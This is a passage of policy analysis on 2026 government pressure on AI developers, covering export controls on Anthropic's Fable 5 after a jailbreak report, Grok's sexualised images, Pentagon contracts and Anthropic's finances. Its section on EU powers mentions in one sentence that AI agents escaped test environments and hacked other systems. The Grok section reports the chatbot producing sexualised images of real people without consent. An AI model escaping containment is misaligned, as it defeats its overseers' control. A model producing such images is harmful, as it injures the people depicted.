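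Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that is-informed letters usually concern chip exports to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for this letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

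Both grounds needed a new interpretation to cover Fable 5. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, though a 2025 rule covered models' parameters (weights). Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote access to software wasn't an export if no code or technology was transferred. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual reason to worry about foreign spies, but knows of no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner in the world.

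Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes the first test of this argument. Legion, a Californian company with developers in Canada, builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. It sued on 23 June. The export statute exempts Commerce from most ordinary review of agency decisions, so Legion had to argue that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the order a week after Legion sued.

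Anthropic had sued the Pentagon, but it did not join Legion's lawsuit. It was negotiating, and the government wanted something Anthropic could supply fairly cheaply. In a hypothetical case where a model earns $20 million a day and a stricter classifier would reduce sales by 1 percent, one day offline would cost as much as 100 days with the stricter classifier.

### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington within two days, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

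On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

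By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers it. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The company says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and called both "extraordinarily strong".

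Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It will report significant jailbreaks quickly and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued or expanded existing practice, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the exact terms remain undisclosed and that Lutnick set no criteria for restoring the controls. He reserved the right to restore them "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

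Anthropic partly relaxed the stricter blocking in September, when it released Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the model would interrupt some users' cybersecurity work about 60 percent less often. The founder of one company that routes customers' requests between models said his users had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions. Fewer interruptions could mean better classifiers or less caution, so the change doesn't show that the old jailbreak works again. It does show that customers press for looser restrictions once a government stops pressing for tighter ones.

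### Was the order justified?

Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 was the same model behind safeguards, so a flaw in those safeguards mattered more than it would have with a weaker model. Outside testers had already found other flaws. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the UK AI Security Institute needed a few hours with the launch version to develop a jailbreak, and about two days to extend it to longer tasks. Unlike a cyberattack, the withdrawal of a model can be reversed, so officials who don't yet know how much a jailbreak exposes have a good reason to act first.

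David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, also questioned Anthropic's attitude, writing that the company had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Officials may have had another worry too. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that nobody had raised this in the talks about the order. A better classifier on Fable 5 wouldn't have solved that problem, although the undisclosed promises might.

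Anthropic mainly objected that the jailbreak revealed nothing new. It reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions a defender would ask. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* describes an open letter whose signatories argued that defenders need the best models to repair flaws before attackers find them. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down hacking abilities that they had earlier called a threat.

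The company tested its own models and had billions of dollars at stake, but outsiders could check its comparison. The comparison is a strong reply to the particular report that led to the order, because if other companies' models could do the same things, removing Fable 5 alone protected almost nobody. It is a weaker reply to the fear that someone would soon find a worse jailbreak in a more capable model.

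### OpenAI's staggered release

The administration asked OpenAI, without sending a letter, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to only about 20 government-approved partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company wrote that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the government lifted the limits by 8 July, after CAISI had tested the model.

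OpenAI may have been reacting to Anthropic's punishment. One person told Axios after the Anthropic order that companies "will not screw with the White House". But Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already working with officials on its release before that order. The order may explain why OpenAI accepted stricter limits than it had expected, but not why it began cooperating.

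### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced on 31 March 2023 that OpenAI must stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on such data, told people too little about it and didn't check users' ages. A bug had also exposed some users' chat titles and payment details on 20 March. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day.

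At first the Garante said what was wrong but not what OpenAI had to do to end the ban. OpenAI offered remedies at a meeting on 5 April, and on 11 April the Garante adopted a list of measures, most of them due by 30 April. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 28 days after the ban was announced. By then OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice and given Europeans a form for refusing the use of their data in training. It also required Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or that they were at least 13 and had a parent's consent.

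The privacy changes lasted, but a child could get past the age check by ticking a box. The Garante had asked for a proper age-verification system by the end of September 2023. OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates users' ages from their behaviour in January 2026, after American families had sued it over teenagers' suicides. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for its earlier conduct, and the company appealed.

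Italy's ban on ChatGPT was easy to avoid. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, and that more Italians used tools to bypass internet blocks. OpenAI still had a reason to settle, because other European regulators had begun asking similar questions and could have copied the ban.

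### Grok and sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

X limited Grok's image generation in public replies to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia did so on 11 January. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. The Philippines blocked the chatbot soon afterwards but restored access within about a week, after the company promised changes. Malaysia ended its block on 23 January. Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February but warned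 that it could reimpose it.

The companies made their first change before any country had blocked Grok, and their main change four days after the first block. By then British and Indian officials had demanded action, American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores, and victims had described the images in newspapers around the world. Indonesia and Malaysia probably account for little of xAI's revenue, so public outrage and the threat of action in larger markets are at least as likely as the blocks to have prompted the changes.

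The new restriction also worked badly at first. After the 14 January announcement, Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another, telling it that the people shown hadn't consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round at the end of the month. Grok had, however, mostly stopped posting such images in its public replies on X.

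### Chips for the Gulf

An export licence can also carry security conditions from the start. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. American officials feared it would pass advanced chips, or what it learned from them, to China. In October 2023 the United States announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced AI chips to the Emirates.

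About seven weeks later, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. By February 2024, G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments. That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement worked out with the US and UAE governments, which included removing Chinese equipment and checking who used the computing power.

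G42 then waited until November 2025 for the Commerce Department to approve large direct chip sales to it. The department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. These conditions limit who can use the chips but don't restrict what the models trained on them may do.

Besides facing American pressure, G42 wanted Microsoft's money and better chips than Huawei could supply. It might therefore have moved towards American suppliers anyway, though probably without selling its Chinese investments so quickly. Its pledge should last for as long as it needs new chips, because each new licence gives Washington another chance to check that G42 is complying.

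### Do narrow demands work faster?

Under pressure, AI developers may add a restriction faster when the demand is narrow, a regulator can check that they have met it, and they then regain access, as with removal from the Unverified List.

| Case | Demand | Time until the developer acted | Change | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fix a reported jailbreak or withdraw the models | Offline in under 5 hours; new classifier within 18 days | Stricter blocking; earlier government access to future models | Anthropic cut interruptions by September; the promises remain |
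| GPT-5.6 | Delay general release for testing | Before the release | About 20 approved partners at first | Ended by 8 July |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Privacy and age protections | Offline in about a day; changes within 28 days | Privacy notice, training opt-out, age confirmation | Privacy changes lasted; age check was weak |
| Grok | Stop sexualised images of real people | First limit a day before the first block; wider limit 4 days after it | Limits on editing photographs | Reuters could still produce such images weeks later |
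| G42 | Cut ties with Chinese suppliers | About 7 weeks after the new licence rule | Pledge to replace equipment; sale of investments | Each new licence renews the pressure |

The Fable 5 and ChatGPT disputes support the claim because the demand in each became more specific over time. The talks with Anthropic stalled while officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and succeeded once the two sides had one technique to block and a way to test the result. OpenAI returned to Italy 17 days after it received a list of measures. But other things changed in the same weeks, as Anthropic approached a share sale and Lutnick faced a lawsuit and questions from Congress.

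The demand on xAI was narrow, and anyone with a Grok account could test whether the company had met it. But the three Asian governments restored access after receiving assurances, while Reuters was still getting the images from Grok. A narrow demand can lead a developer to announce a restriction quickly, but whether the restriction works depends on someone testing it before governments restore access.

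A narrow demand can also fail if the developer has little to lose. In January 2025, the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected, and the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante blocked its chatbot, and DeepSeek made no quick changes to regain the Italian market. When South Korea suspended downloads of the same app that February, DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and the app returned after about ten weeks.

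The claim is also partly true by definition, because a small task takes less time than a large one. Governments may choose narrow demands when they already expect the developer to agree. The date access returns shows only when the government was satisfied, and for Grok that was before the problem was solved. The evidence favours specific demands, but the cases are too few, and most of them too famous, to show how many days such demands save.

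### Standing powers in Europe and proposed powers in Washington

The Garante used general privacy law and Commerce used export rules, but the European Union now has a law written for AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

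The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to developers with turnover above €500 million, so one with €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the fine. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

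The first targets may be Anthropic and OpenAI, which both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked them how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can still act against models on the European market, but not over the conduct that prompted its questions.

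The United States has no equivalent law. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for testing advanced models before release and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing", but ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. Four House members, two from each party, then sent Lutnick a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, what would persuade him to lift the licensing order, and whether he had followed the consultation process in the export statute.

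Three proposals before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, the newsletter Transformer reported in December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

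In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process might have spared the company 18 days offline, because other models' ability to do the same things would have come up before the order rather than after it.

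Ad hoc orders are fast. Lutnick acted the day after Jassy's call, which a regulator required to hold a hearing first could not have done. A statute can preserve that speed by allowing a short emergency suspension followed by a prompt hearing, much as the D.C. Circuit allowed for urgent cases when it ruled for Hesai. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce take a smaller step within existing law and publish the technical thresholds that make a model subject to control.

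Someone would still have to define a dangerous jailbreak, and the industry has no agreed standard. Anthropic and several partners have drafted one that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets a 0, however easy it is to use. The jailbreak in Amazon's report would rate at or near the bottom, based on Anthropic's account of that report. A regulator would be unwise to adopt a scale from the companies it regulates without testing it on cases they would prefer to rate low.

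A power to approve every release would also give officials more leverage than they had in June, when Lutnick had to find and defend a legal basis for stopping Fable 5. Under a law like the MONITOR Act, an official might be able to keep a model off the market just by not deciding, and could use the delay to seek an unrelated concession, such as an "all lawful uses" clause. Deadlines for decisions and a short list of permitted grounds for refusal would make that harder.

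## Contracts, revenue and relocation after the 2026 disputes

By early May 2026, at least six companies, including Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, had agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI in classified systems for any lawful purpose, and only Anthropic had refused (Fortune, 2026). Six acceptances out of seven is far above the 30 percent rate in the earlier permissive-supplier illustration, so the department had several suppliers to choose from. But a company that accepts an "all lawful uses" clause can still negotiate other limits, and the six didn't all get the same terms.

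### What the other suppliers accepted

| Supplier | "All lawful uses" | Written limits | Safeguards on the model | Later amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepted, 27 February | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control; no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | OpenAI says it controls them | 2 March: no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
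| xAI | Accepted, February | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google | Accepted, 27 April | No domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control"; no veto for Google | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Unknown |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Accepted by early May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Refused | Its existing terms barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Claude Gov records risk scores that Anthropic can't see | None agreed |

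Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts that OpenAI reached its agreement with the Department of War within hours of Hegseth's declaration against Anthropic. OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract's limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes that policy itself, and its current directive regulates autonomous weapons without banning them.

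The original limit on surveillance was also narrow. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the government can legally buy data about Americans from brokers and have an AI analyse it, which may amount to mass surveillance. The amendment of 2 March largely addressed this by prohibiting "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased data. It still allows the department to collect data about Americans while looking for something else.

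OpenAI promises more in its own statements than in the clauses it published. It says it has full discretion over its "safety stack" (the classifiers and other checks around the model), provides the model only through the cloud, and keeps its security-cleared staff involved. It also says the department can't loosen the limits by changing the law, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, but in the published clauses only the directive on autonomous weapons has a version date. OpenAI says the department affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement, but it doesn't quote a clause saying so. The unpublished parts of the contract may contain all of these terms. The Intercept (2026) found the company's changing explanations muddled and thought they raised more doubts about what it would do for the government.

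Google's terms appear looser. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* relays a report by The Information that the contract allows "any lawful government purpose" and that its full details are classified. The two sides reportedly agreed on the limits in the table, but Google has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google therefore can't enforce those limits, which makes them closer to a statement of intent. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, while OpenAI says it decides on its own.

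That difference probably matters more than the wording on surveillance. A contract limit depends on the department's good faith, because nobody outside can see how it uses a classified system. A classifier that OpenAI runs can block a request whatever the user intends. If Google has to relax its classifiers on request, the department can remove both the contract limits and the classifiers' restrictions without changing suppliers.

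OpenAI's amendment also makes it harder to explain the department's dispute with Anthropic as a disagreement about surveillance. Three days after Anthropic's deadline passed, the department agreed to a written limit on domestic surveillance with OpenAI that covered much of what Anthropic had wanted. The department may have objected less to the limit than to a supplier deciding when it applied. It may also have found it easier to concede the point to a company that hadn't defied it in public. OpenAI got the stronger wording only after Anthropic's refusal had drawn attention to the issue, so the refusal may have helped improve OpenAI's contract.

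### Policies that changed before the dispute

Most of these companies had relaxed their rules on military work well before Hegseth demanded the clause in January 2026. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. That June, Anthropic said it would make exceptions for selected government agencies, for example to allow analysis of foreign intelligence. In November 2024 Meta let American defence agencies and their contractors use its Llama models. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

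Google had made that promise in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company also let the contract lapse. When employees objected to the new agreement in 2026, Google told them it "proudly" works with the military, Fortune reports. Staff opposition is part of D, what a developer loses by dropping a restriction, and that part seems to be much smaller at Google than it was in 2018.

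Anthropic's punishment cannot have caused any of these changes. When Google dropped its promise, it cited international competition for AI leadership, and the prospect of large defence contracts gave every developer a commercial reason to do the same. The punishment may still have made the last step easier. Fortune notes that Google could now argue that refusing such a clause carries significant legal and business risks. Before February 2026, managers making that argument had no example to give sceptical employees.

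Google did keep one restriction. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Google lost only a chance at the prize money. A developer that never offers a product for some purpose is in a much safer position than one that sells it and then limits its use, because the government has not come to depend on it.

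### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

On 15 June the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since the dispute began (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). That was 102 days into the 180 days its chief information officer had allowed on 5 March, so the work was slightly ahead of an even pace.

The figure is weak evidence that Claude was easy to replace. A workflow could be anything from summarising emails to planning an operation, and organisations normally move the easy ones first. A count of workflows also doesn't measure how the replacements compare in cost or quality. The department had a reason to make the change look painless, since its announcement came three days after the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and one day after Hegseth boasted of having thrown Anthropic out "forever".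 By the department's own count, up to a third of the workflows still ran on Anthropic's models more than three months after Hegseth called the company a risk to national security.

Parts of the government also kept using Anthropic's strongest models. Axios reported in April that the NSA, which belongs to the department, was using Mythos despite the designation. OpenAI said its own contract didn't cover the NSA. Mythos was also unusually good at finding software flaws. This fits the earlier point that having a more capable model protects a restrictive developer, at least for work where the lead is large and the customer doesn't need the forbidden uses. Several rivals were evidently good enough for routine office work.

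The department didn't soften its public position as it moved away from Claude. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that on 3 September, a week after Judge Lin's ruling, Michael posted that Anthropic was still a designated risk "for the Defense Industrial Base". The section 4713 designation was still in force, but Michael's phrase covers the whole defence industry, without the exception for contractors' other work that government lawyers had described in court.

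### Anthropic's revenue before and after

An American company must publish a registration statement, called an S-1, setting out its finances and risks before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. The 2026 figures below come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research profile that summarises the filing. The figure for late 2025 is the full year's revenue minus revenue for the first nine months.

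| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1.4 | | |
| October–December 2025 | 2.0 | about 46% | |
| January–March 2026 | 4.7 | 132% | Federal ban, contractor ban and designations; California injunction on 26 March |
| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | 144% | Section 4713 designation stays in force; Fable 5 goes offline on 12 June |
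| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 47% | Fable 5 returns on 1 July; the two courts reach opposite rulings |

Revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third, but we can't tell whether the government's measures reduced it without knowing how fast Anthropic would have grown otherwise. Some press coverage has nonetheless treated such growth as proof that the measures did no harm. Suppose they cost the company 5 percent of its revenue from April to September. Without them, revenue for those six months would have been about $30 billion instead of $28.5 billion, and second-quarter growth would have been 157 percent instead of 144. Because the company was growing so quickly, its accounts would not reveal that $1.5 billion loss.

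There is also no good company to compare Anthropic with. OpenAI is the most similar developer, but it took over some of Anthropic's government work and may have won worried customers too, so comparing the two would count some losses twice. Anthropic was also growing fast before the dispute. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

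The slowdown in the third quarter is equally poor evidence of harm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without these price cuts, growth would have been about 52 percent, so they explain only a little of the slowdown. Most of it may reflect how hard it is to keep more than doubling revenue every quarter. Some customers may have bought less after seeing Fable 5 become unavailable overnight, but the filing's totals don't distinguish them from customers who switched to a cheaper model.

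#### What the filing reveals about exposure

Anthropic told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases or ask for extra contractual protection (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus because shareholders may sue over an omission. These warnings therefore don't measure what Anthropic lost, and neither do its court filings, since it had to prove there that it would suffer harm.

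The filing gives better information about how much revenue the government could take away. Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The share may be so small partly because the government had stopped buying, but the $200 million agreement was always small compared with revenue of $33 billion in nine months. Under the affordability rule, G therefore hardly matters for Anthropic, and whether it can afford its restrictions depends almost entirely on its other customers and how many of them the government can frighten. SpaceX, by contrast, told investors in its own filing that good relations with US agencies are critical to its business, so the effect of the same threat would depend far less on third parties.

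Anthropic is vulnerable to losing a few large accounts, even though it has millions of small customers. Sacra reports that its five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing one of them would cut revenue by about 5 percent on average, which is more than the share that changed the decision in the affordability example. A government might therefore put more pressure on Anthropic by talking to the chief executives of a few large customers than by issuing a ban.

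Anthropic also has little room to lose revenue. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion, partly because of short-term computing costs and charitable charges. With 5 percent less revenue and the same costs, the loss would have been about $1.4 billion. The company has committed to spending roughly $895 billion on computing and other obligations, with about $70 billion due within a year. It had $147 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could survive a bad quarter or two, but a long fall in sales would force it to cut its plans.

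Enforcing restrictions also costs developers revenue from customers who break them, regardless of what governments do. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5 to 7 percent of its revenue over the nine months, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers may have broken ordinary business rules, such as a ban on reselling access. Even so, fully enforcing its existing terms could cost the company several times what its government contracts are worth.

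#### Investors and consumers

The dispute didn't keep investors away. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published days earlier, described a sale that would have raised about $64 billion at the top of its price range, or $74 billion with the extra shares reserved for the banks. Like Zhipu's investors in Hong Kong, these buyers were paying for growth, and they might have paid even more if Anthropic had not been in a dispute with the government.

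New shareholders also can't easily make Anthropic drop a restriction. The co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to weigh its stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. These arrangements protect its willingness to bear a loss, but investors can still refuse to invest if it needs more money.

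Consumers responded quickly and mostly in Anthropic's favour. Claude reached first place among free iPhone apps in the United States on 28 February. The app analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often that day as the day before. But this was a weekend of intense publicity, and Claude started with far fewer users than ChatGPT. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4 percent of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6 percent for ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

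Subscriptions, which include many business accounts, made up 21 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A 10 percent rise in subscription income from the publicity would have added about 2 percent to total revenue, enough to offset the loss of government revenue but not the loss of one of the company's largest customers.

#### Companies that build on Claude

The designation also affected companies whose products contain Claude. In May the design software maker Figma disclosed that it might lose government sales, because it had built the AI features in its federal products on Claude and might not find a suitable replacement (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others*, 2026). Figma hadn't refused any demand. Its position shows how secondary pressure reaches a supplier's supplier. A careful company in the same position might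 build its next product on a model from a developer that isn't in a dispute with the government. No company's accounts would show that loss, because Anthropic wouldn't know it had been considered.

Larger companies were harder to scare. Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which sell access to Claude through their cloud services, told customers in early March that they could keep using it for work outside the Defense Department. This matched Anthropic's reading of the designation. Its chief executive told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation applied only to using Claude directly as part of a contract with the department. All three cloud companies do a great deal of business with the Pentagon, so they had much to lose if Hegseth had enforced his original declaration. But they had lawyers to tell them that he probably couldn't, they earned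 large revenues from Claude, and they had invested in Anthropic.

Customers can also leave for ordinary reasons. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. If Spellbook had also sold to the government, an observer might easily have blamed the designation for the move.

### More suppliers, most of them very large

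The Pentagon now has more suppliers of advanced AI for classified work than it had before the dispute. Claude had been the main model on its classified networks, and the department said in June that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". Whatever one thinks of its treatment of Anthropic, the department has a good case for this, because an outage, a bankruptcy or a change of mind at a single supplier could disrupt military work. Cameron Stanley, the department's head of AI, described avoiding dependence on one vendor as a priority when Google signed. The dispute probably sped up a change that had begun by mid-2025, when the department awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

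A market can remain concentrated even as it gains suppliers. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. Six equal suppliers would score about 1,670. If one of the six had 70 percent of the spending and the others had 6 percent each, the score would be 5,080, about the same as if there were two equal suppliers. Nobody outside the government knows how it divides this spending.

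The new suppliers are some of the largest companies in the world, or belong to them. A small developer would struggle to pay for security clearances, secure data centres and lawyers, and after 2026 it also has to consider whether it could survive a designation. Google, Microsoft and Amazon gain because they supply the Pentagon directly, rent computing power to AI developers and sell those developers' models. Google's contracts to host Anthropic's computing are worth at least $121 billion. So the episode spread the government's purchases across more companies but favoured those that were already powerful, and Anthropic's exclusion removed the only supplier that had insisted on its own limits.

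### How far a race to be the most permissive has gone

In a full race of this kind, each supplier would offer fewer restrictions than the last to win the work. Some of the evidence fits this pattern. Google signed two months after OpenAI and conceded more, at least on safety settings. By then, several competitors had agreed to the clause, and the government had penalized a company that refused.

Much of the rest looks more like a large buyer setting a standard. Hegseth ordered the clause for every AI contract in January, so suppliers could arrive at the same wording without competing with one another. OpenAI's limits became tighter after it signed because the public objected. Google left the drone contest. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted tighter controls on their newest models, and neither appears to have told ordinary customers that any lawful use was now allowed.

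The public has seen only some of the terms of two of the contracts, which is thin evidence for a trend. At most, it supports the claim that competition has lowered the minimum safety restrictions in contracts for US military work, where the buyer is powerful and outsiders can't check what happens. Competition hasn't yet done the same elsewhere. If other suppliers follow Google in letting the government adjust their safeguards, a second buyer could ask for the same thing.

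### Offers from abroad, and the ties that hold a frontier developer

A developer under pressure at home could in principle move abroad. The *Financial Times* reported in April that British officials had drawn up proposals to attract more of Anthropic's business, including a larger London office and a second stock market listing there. Later that month Anthropic announced that it would take London offices with room for about 800 people, roughly four times its staff in the city. It was already opening offices abroad before the dispute, so the dispute may have had little effect on its expansion. The company has not relocated. Its November filing still gives a San Francisco headquarters and Delaware incorporation, and it chose an American exchange for its shares.

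Several Chinese-founded AI companies have left China. HeyGen, which makes AI video software, moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles. Manus, which sells an AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, after the US Treasury began asking about an American investment in it. That December, Meta agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion. China's government reviewed the sale and in April 2026 ordered the companies to undo it.

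These companies could move because they had few ties to a place. Both had small teams, and Manus relied on other developers' models, including Claude, so it didn't need large data centres of its own. The Chinese state could still put pressure on Manus after it left, through laws on technology exports and foreign investment, and through founders who had family and colleagues in China. The November chip rule gives other Chinese developers a new reason to move, since it applies to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. But to escape the rule they would have to move the parent company too, and Beijing has shown that it may object.

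A frontier developer in the United States has many more ties to the country. Anthropic's computing commitments run as far as 2045, and it can't move a data centre abroad. Most of its senior researchers live in California and could join a rival without moving. American tax law generally still treats a company that moves abroad as American if its old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new foreign parent, unless much of its business is in the new country.

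Export law may be the strongest barrier to relocation. A company that moves abroad has to take its models and technical knowledge with it, and in June the Commerce Department claimed the power to require a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5. A government willing to claim that power, even on doubtful legal grounds, would be very unlikely to let a company take the model's parameters abroad.

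Moving abroad might not reduce the pressure much. The United States can put a foreign company on the Entity List, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Anthropic won in California largely because of those rights. A company that moved to London to escape an American designation would lose its best legal argument and would probably still need American chips and customers. Threatening to relocate is therefore more useful than relocating, though the threat is not very convincing.

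### Foreign customers after June

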